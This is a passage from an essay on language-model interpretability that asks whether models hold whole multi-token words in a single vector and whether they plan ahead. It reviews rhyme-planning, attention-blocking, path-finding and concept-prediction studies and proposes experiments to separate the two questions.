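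Such errors should lower overall accuracy, but it fell by only 0.3 percentage points in English and Arabic Wikipedia and 0.6 points in PubMed. The averaging baseline had a much larger drop in Arabic, from the original model's 53.5 per cent to 21.1 per cent. This may be because its output vectors resembled tokens that many words share. But the baseline also used averaged input vectors, so the drop could have come from the model processing the input words incorrectly.

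The small losses therefore make pure imitation unlikely as a general explanation, though it could still work for words whose first token rarely begins another word. For a particular word, what matters is the difference between the two scores,

$$(u_{\text{unhappiness}} - u_{\text{un}}) \cdot h.$$

If the final hidden state contains information about the whole word, this difference should be larger before "unhappiness" than before other words that start with "un". Measuring it would be a better test than overall accuracy. A baseline that started from the first token's output vector, instead of from the average of all the token vectors, would also help.

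The trained correction is another possible explanation, since its matrix $W$ has nearly 17 million entries. If there are no more than 4,096 new words and their starting vectors are linearly independent, some $W$ can map those vectors to any set of output vectors. In principle, training could therefore have found a good output vector for each word, whatever its starting vector. The poor results of the averaging baseline suggest that this did not happen in the short training, and that the vectors taken from the model's hidden states supplied something useful.

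This is moderate evidence that the state before a word contains information about more than its first token. The map $T$ was fitted only on single tokens, yet it turned a state from reading a multi-token word into a vector useful for writing that word. This suggests some connection between how the model reads a word and how it represents the word it is about to write. But the information could be a set of general features, such as "negative emotion" and "noun", which happen to fit "unhappiness" best. The experiment also can't show where second tokens normally come from, because the new token replaces all the word's tokens at once.

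### A concept with nothing to write

Models sometimes represent something for which no correct output exists. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji, but many models respond to a request for one as if it did. Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) examines this behavior. Models have written one wrong emoji after another, and *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) lists a horse face, a tropical fish, a dolphin and a spiral shell among the typical answers.

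duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two of Vogel's suggestions for why models treat the emoji as real. Many people believe that it exists, so the training data may say so, or models may generalise from the many other sea animals that have an emoji. Someone did formally propose a seahorse, but the proposal failed in 2018.

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of what happens when a model tries to write a seahorse emoji. The model builds a final hidden state that amounts to "seahorse" plus "emoji", just as it would build one close to the output vector for "hello" to write "hello". No token matches the combination, so the output step picks the closest one, such as a fish. Spicker says Vogel's logit lens analysis supports this explanation because something like "seahorse + emoji" appears in the late layers.

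Spicker attributes the failure to the lack of a seahorse token. That can't be the whole explanation, since models write "New York City" without a single token for the whole name. Unlike the seahorse emoji, "New York City" has a correct sequence of tokens.

The wrong answers also suggest that the error may occur after the first token. The four emoji that Spicker lists are each four bytes long and share their first three bytes. If a tokenizer splits emoji after those bytes, the first token is the same for all four animals, and only the last token determines whether the model produces a fish or a horse. The model would then need the information about the seahorse at that later position too.

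The seahorse emoji case is evidence that a model can represent a target before writing it, even when the target has no token. It is weaker evidence that the model stores the target as a single vector, because the logit lens can only list separate tokens, and the model could be adding its representations of "seahorse" and "emoji" instead. It also doesn't show that the model carries the target forward, because the user's request contains the word "seahorse" and the model can look it up again at every step.

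### Blocking the path from the first choice

An experiment on attention could separate the two accounts more directly. At "in", the model chooses "New". Researchers could prevent all later positions from attending to "in" and measure how much less likely "York" becomes:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{York} \mid c, \text{New}) - \log P_{\text{blocked}}(\text{York} \mid c, \text{New}).$$

$\Delta$ should be large if the model carries the name forward from "in", and small if it recomputes "York" from "New" and "Madison Square Garden". Researchers could run the test on thousands of existing sentences, because the model's hidden states at "New" are the same whether it has written the token or read it.

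A large drop alone would not establish the writing claim, because a model that recomputes the name could also use information from the position of "in", such as the word itself and perhaps a general summary of the sentence. The test therefore needs a comparison with pairs of tokens that are equally predictable but don't form a unit, such as "yellow fruit" after "A banana is a". If blocking harmed both kinds equally, the position would seem to supply only general information. A larger drop for names would support the writing claim.

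The pairs would have to match in how predictable the second token is, both from the full text and from the first token alone. "York" often follows "New", while "fruit" rarely follows "yellow", so a model could lose the context and still predict "York" well. Names that share a first token, such as San Marino and San Francisco, are useful because the model needs the context to choose between them.

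Researchers could also vary the layer at which the block begins. A block starting just above the layer where a whole-phrase vector forms at "in" would remove access to that vector but leave the information from lower layers, including the word "in" itself. If the block still impaired names more than other pairs, general information from the lower layers would be a less likely explanation.

A small drop would be harder to interpret, because the model might normally use a vector at "in" but rely on "Garden" when that vector is unavailable. The reverse block would help with this by letting later positions attend to "in" but to nothing before it, so that any information about the arena would have to come through the hidden states at "in". If the model still chose "York" over "Orleans", those states would be sufficient for the second token, though they might encode only that the city is large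 and in the north-eastern United States, not its name. Blocking most of the text also disrupts the model severely, so this test would need the same comparison with non-units.

Existing measurements cover parts of this path. Feucht and colleagues found that the output of a concept induction head just before a copied name can slightly raise the probability of the name's second token, but in that case the name is already in the text. Kaplan and colleagues measured how strongly the second token of a word attends to the first, which concerns how a model combines the tokens of a word in its input. When a model generates a word, it predicts the second token at the first token's position, so the relevant attention runs from there to the previous position, where it predicted the first token. Comparing this with the attention from single-token words to the position before them would show whether attention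 to that position is stronger when a word is unfinished. Stronger attention in the middle or upper layers would fit the carried-forward account, and blocking it would show whether the prediction of the second token depends on it.

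## What whole-phrase representation does and does not imply for planning

Suppose a blocking experiment showed that a model forms a vector for New York City at "in" and writes all three tokens from it. The model would then represent "City" before writing any of the name. This would confirm the writing claim, but it would show only that the model had selected a name. That selection already fixes "York" and "City", so the model doesn't have to work out how to reach "City".

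### What planning requires

Planning here means representing a later output, the target, in advance and choosing the words before it to lead to it. The target must lie beyond the unit the model is currently writing, and its representation must influence intervening words that could have been different.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a model's representation of a future word to cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as early as "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" anyway, because "is" is predictable without knowing the capital, so the example doesn't meet the second condition.

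More formally, suppose researchers replace a model's representation of a target $g$ with that of another target $g'$. Let $c$ be the text so far, $u_g$ the words the model originally wrote on the way to $g$, and $u_{g'}$ the words it writes after the replacement. If the model plans, the new words should suit the new target better than the old ones did:

$$P(g' \mid c, u_{g'}) > P(g' \mid c, u_g).$$

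The researchers would have to measure both probabilities without the replacement, so that any difference comes from the words. If the target is a multi-token unit, all its tokens belong to $g$ and none to $u_g$. Nothing comes between "in" and "New York City", so the condition can't hold there.

Whole-phrase vectors and planning can therefore occur separately or together, as these hypothetical examples show.

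| | With planning | Without planning |
|---|---|---|
| With a whole-phrase vector | After a line ending in "pity", the model forms a vector for New York City and writes "She caught the train to New York City". | After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model forms a vector for New York City and writes the name from it. |
| Without a whole-phrase vector | The model writes "an" because it represents "apple", a single token, as the next word. | The model writes "New" and then works out "York" from the text so far. |

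### A rhyme several words ahead

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the target word comes at the end of a line that the model could write in many ways. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

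The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature here is a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a recognisable concept. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model write "green" instead of a rhyme by inserting a direction for that word.

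The two lines differ from the fourth word on. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, and "a powerful" leads up to something abstract. "Like a starving rabbit" is not a set phrase, so the change is hard to explain as the completion of a stored unit. A feature for "rabbit" might also make words associated with animals more likely, even if the model isn't choosing them to reach the rhyme. That could explain "starving", but it explains the comparison with "like" less well.

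Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which other researchers can't examine.

### A general test for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this kind of evidence into a test that does not depend on a particular task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write token $y_m$. A feature at an earlier position counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

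- **Future-token encoding:** the model's output step, applied to the feature's direction, ranks $y_m$ among the top $K$ tokens.
- **Precursor influence:** when researchers subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the hidden state, the next token changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes $y_m$ but affects the output only at the step that produces $y_m$, the researchers classify it as improvisation. They label a case "can't say" if $y_m$ already appears in the prompt or if subtracting the feature makes the model write nonsense. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every position of a 100-token text would take more than 40 million tests. The researchers therefore first narrow the search to features that explain most of the prediction of the next token.

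They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the model seemed to combine information about the sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". A model can therefore write a good rhyme without planning it.

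The researchers then tested 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, while the other 36 received neither label. The model switched between planning and improvising across similar problems, and even from one token to the next. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it planned towards both the correct formula and a wrong one, and it wrote the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong one.

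In one of the planned solutions, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which let it add the instruction `key=lambda x: x[1]`. When the researchers suppressed features for the "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The comma was therefore a real choice. But `key=lambda x: x[1]` is also a stock Python expression, and if the model stores it as a unit, the comma may just be how that unit begins.

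Another example is harder to accept as planning. For a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that counted as planning for a "2" in the formula was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt first mentions tetrahedral numbers after that word, as in "find the nth tetrahedral number", the hidden state at "find" can't contain information about them. In that case, the feature could still affect the output, but it couldn't be a plan for this formula.

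### How a name could pass without planning

A multi-token name could meet both of these criteria. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", let $y_n$ be "New" and $y_m$ be "City". Suppose a feature for New York City is active at "in" and its direction promotes "City". If researchers subtract that direction, the model might write "Los Angeles" instead. The next token would change from "New" to "Los", the token in between would change from "York" to "Angeles", and "City" would disappear. Because "City" isn't in the prompt, the result would count as planning, although the model had only chosen a name.

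A two-token name can't pass in this way, because no token lies between its first and last. The problem affects units of three or more tokens, which include many names, rare words and stock expressions in code.

The simplest remedy is to treat the whole unit as the target and require a change in the words before it. Researchers would need to know which sequences the model treats as units. They could use the repetition test from *From Tokens to Words* and count a sequence as a unit if the model can write it from a single hidden state. This would miss units that the model can't repeat, so researchers should also run the planning test on names in simple factual sentences. If the test were often positive there, its results for code would be less convincing.

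### A word as the content of a plan

Hanna and Ameisen studied planning over a shorter distance, in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, features for accounting were active at "is" and activated features that promote "an". When the researchers removed the features for the planned word, the model was less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the activations of these features by five in cases where the model had wrongly written "a", "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that call for "a", which the models tend to write by default.

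The features for the planned word, "accountant", seemed just to represent the word, as they would in a text about accountants, and were not specific to planning. In a Spanish version, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la", they responded to the target word in English, which has no grammatical gender. Such a representation becomes part of a plan when it affects the words before the target. A model could use the same representation to understand a sentence or answer a question without planning.

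A vector for "accountant" might promote "an" only because it resembles the output vector for that token. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen increased the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features, including those for the articles.

They also discuss whether the model might treat "an accountant" as one multi-token unit that starts with "an", just as "New York City" starts with "New". They reply that models also plan in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct continuation is "is 1". A stored unit is a much less plausible explanation there, because the model has to calculate the number before it can choose the verb. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the calculation but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

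This reply is reasonable, though it doesn't rule out a stored unit for "an accountant" itself. Kim and Lee's artificial tokens are better evidence on that point, because a model can't have stored a phrase containing a token it had never seen.

### Whether smaller models plan whole lines

In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning. They suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for a different rhyme. The larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test whether the earlier words in that line had made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original one and kept the new rhyme features active. The models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, so the changed wording had not helped.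 In most cases, Qwen-3 seemed to start the second line with little planning and, near its end, retrieve the rhyme from the first line.

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added the difference at a single position at the end of the first line. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply that word again. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led to their own.

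The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues avoided this, but a model can pass their test by completing a phrase rather than planning. For example, one of their lines ends with "in vain". A model that improvises most of the line and then starts this phrase would pass, because "vain" is easy to predict after "in".

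In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that a feature for "night" was active just before Qwen-3 14B wrote "in the night". They call this local planning, but if the model stores "in the night" as a unit, it may only have chosen its next phrase, without planning the rhyme. Removing the whole final phrase, instead of only its last word, would test whether the earlier part of the line also leads towards the rhyme.

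Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models keep information about the rhyme. They trained probes to predict the second rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model writes it. The advantage of this position over the first token of the next line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

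When Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. It did so in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break, and relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In Gemma, the rhyme information moved to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect.

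Size alone can't explain this difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan, since it can get the rhyme from the previous word. Gemma's use of the line break doesn't prove that it plans, because Ma and Rui measured whether the final rhyme changed, not whether the model had already chosen a particular word or adapted the rest of the line to it.

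The studies also differ in what they accept as a target. Nainani and colleagues require a specific token, while Maar and colleagues accept a property of the target, such as its sound. A model may represent that the last word of a line must rhyme with "pain" without yet having selected "rain" or "vain".

### Prepared in advance or useful already

In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine examined whether models prepare information for later tokens (pre-caching) or produce it only as a by-product of predicting the next token (breadcrumbs). According to Nainani and colleagues, the study found little signal about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Either explanation could account for such a signal.

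Even clear evidence of pre-caching would not establish planning, because a model could store "York" at "in" for use one step later without letting it affect any other word. In the accountant example, however, representing the later word already helps the model choose "an". Training on the next token alone would reward that representation, so a search for information with no immediate use could miss it. Hanna and Ameisen draw a similar distinction, noting that some earlier work, including the 2024 study, concerns representations that do not help with the next token.

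Ordinary training may also put little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model continues from the correct word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they train on text they have written, because they then have to continue from their own mistakes.

### Looking further ahead and considering alternatives

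Names and stock phrases are less of a problem in tasks where every sequence is new. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write a path from point 1 to point 2 through random networks of numbered points. Each prompt listed a different set of connections, so the model could not retrieve a path as a familiar unit.

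The researchers compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes and measured how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the codes for later steps. If $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are two such codes, their mutual information is

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The measure of dependence between two codes is zero if knowing one does not help predict the other. In an artificial grammar, where the next token depends mostly on nearby ones, the measure fell to about a fifth of its initial level after ten tokens. On short path-finding problems, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. We would expect this if the model worked backwards from the destination.

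They also tested whether the models keep track of alternatives, using networks with two correct paths and a decoy. On short paths, the hidden states of a model trained in the usual way contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not choose as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. A model trained to predict several tokens at once had a ratio of 1.82 on longer paths and solved 85 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary model.

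These results are consistent with planning, but they show only statistical dependence. If a model always writes its most probable token, the prompt determines the whole path, so the model's hidden states must contain information about every later step in some form. The measured values therefore depend on what the compression keeps. To show planning, researchers would have to change the representation of a later point and check whether the model produces a different first point that leads to the new later one.

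### Predicting concepts before tokens

In most of these experiments, researchers looked for targets in models trained to predict one token at a time. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built ConceptLM, a model that has to predict something larger than a single token. They claim that it "implicitly implements planning before generation".

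ConceptLM averages the hidden states of four adjacent tokens to form a vector that the researchers call a concept. It predicts the next concept from the earlier ones, adds the prediction to the hidden states of individual tokens, and then predicts the tokens. Because every group has four tokens, the concepts don't correspond to words or names. If a group ends after "New", then "York City" falls into the next group with the two tokens that follow it.

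The model divides each concept vector into segments and predicts segment $s$ as a weighted sum of 64 stored vectors:

$$\hat{c}^{\,s} = \sum_{n=1}^{64} w_n^s\, e_n^s.$$

Training ConceptLM reduces the squared distance between the predicted and the actual concept. If two continuations are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected error lies halfway between their concepts. ConceptLM is also trained to predict the next token, which may change this, but the method does not require the model to select one continuation before generating text.

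Liu and colleagues support their design mainly with benchmark results. Their 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 averaged 45.1 per cent on nine tests, compared with 43.9 for the standard model. When they added concept prediction to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it further, it averaged 47.6 per cent, compared with 47.5 for the original model with the same additional training. These scores suggest that predicting concepts can make a model somewhat better, particularly a small one, but they don't show how the model chooses its words.

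Even a concept that fully determined the next four tokens would not necessarily be a plan. Suppose each word is one token, and ConceptLM predicts a concept for "like a starving rabbit" and writes those words from it. The concept vector would represent the whole phrase, so the model need not have chosen "like a starving" in order to reach "rabbit". A better test would replace the representation of a target in a later group of tokens and check whether the model writes different words in the current group to lead up to the new target.
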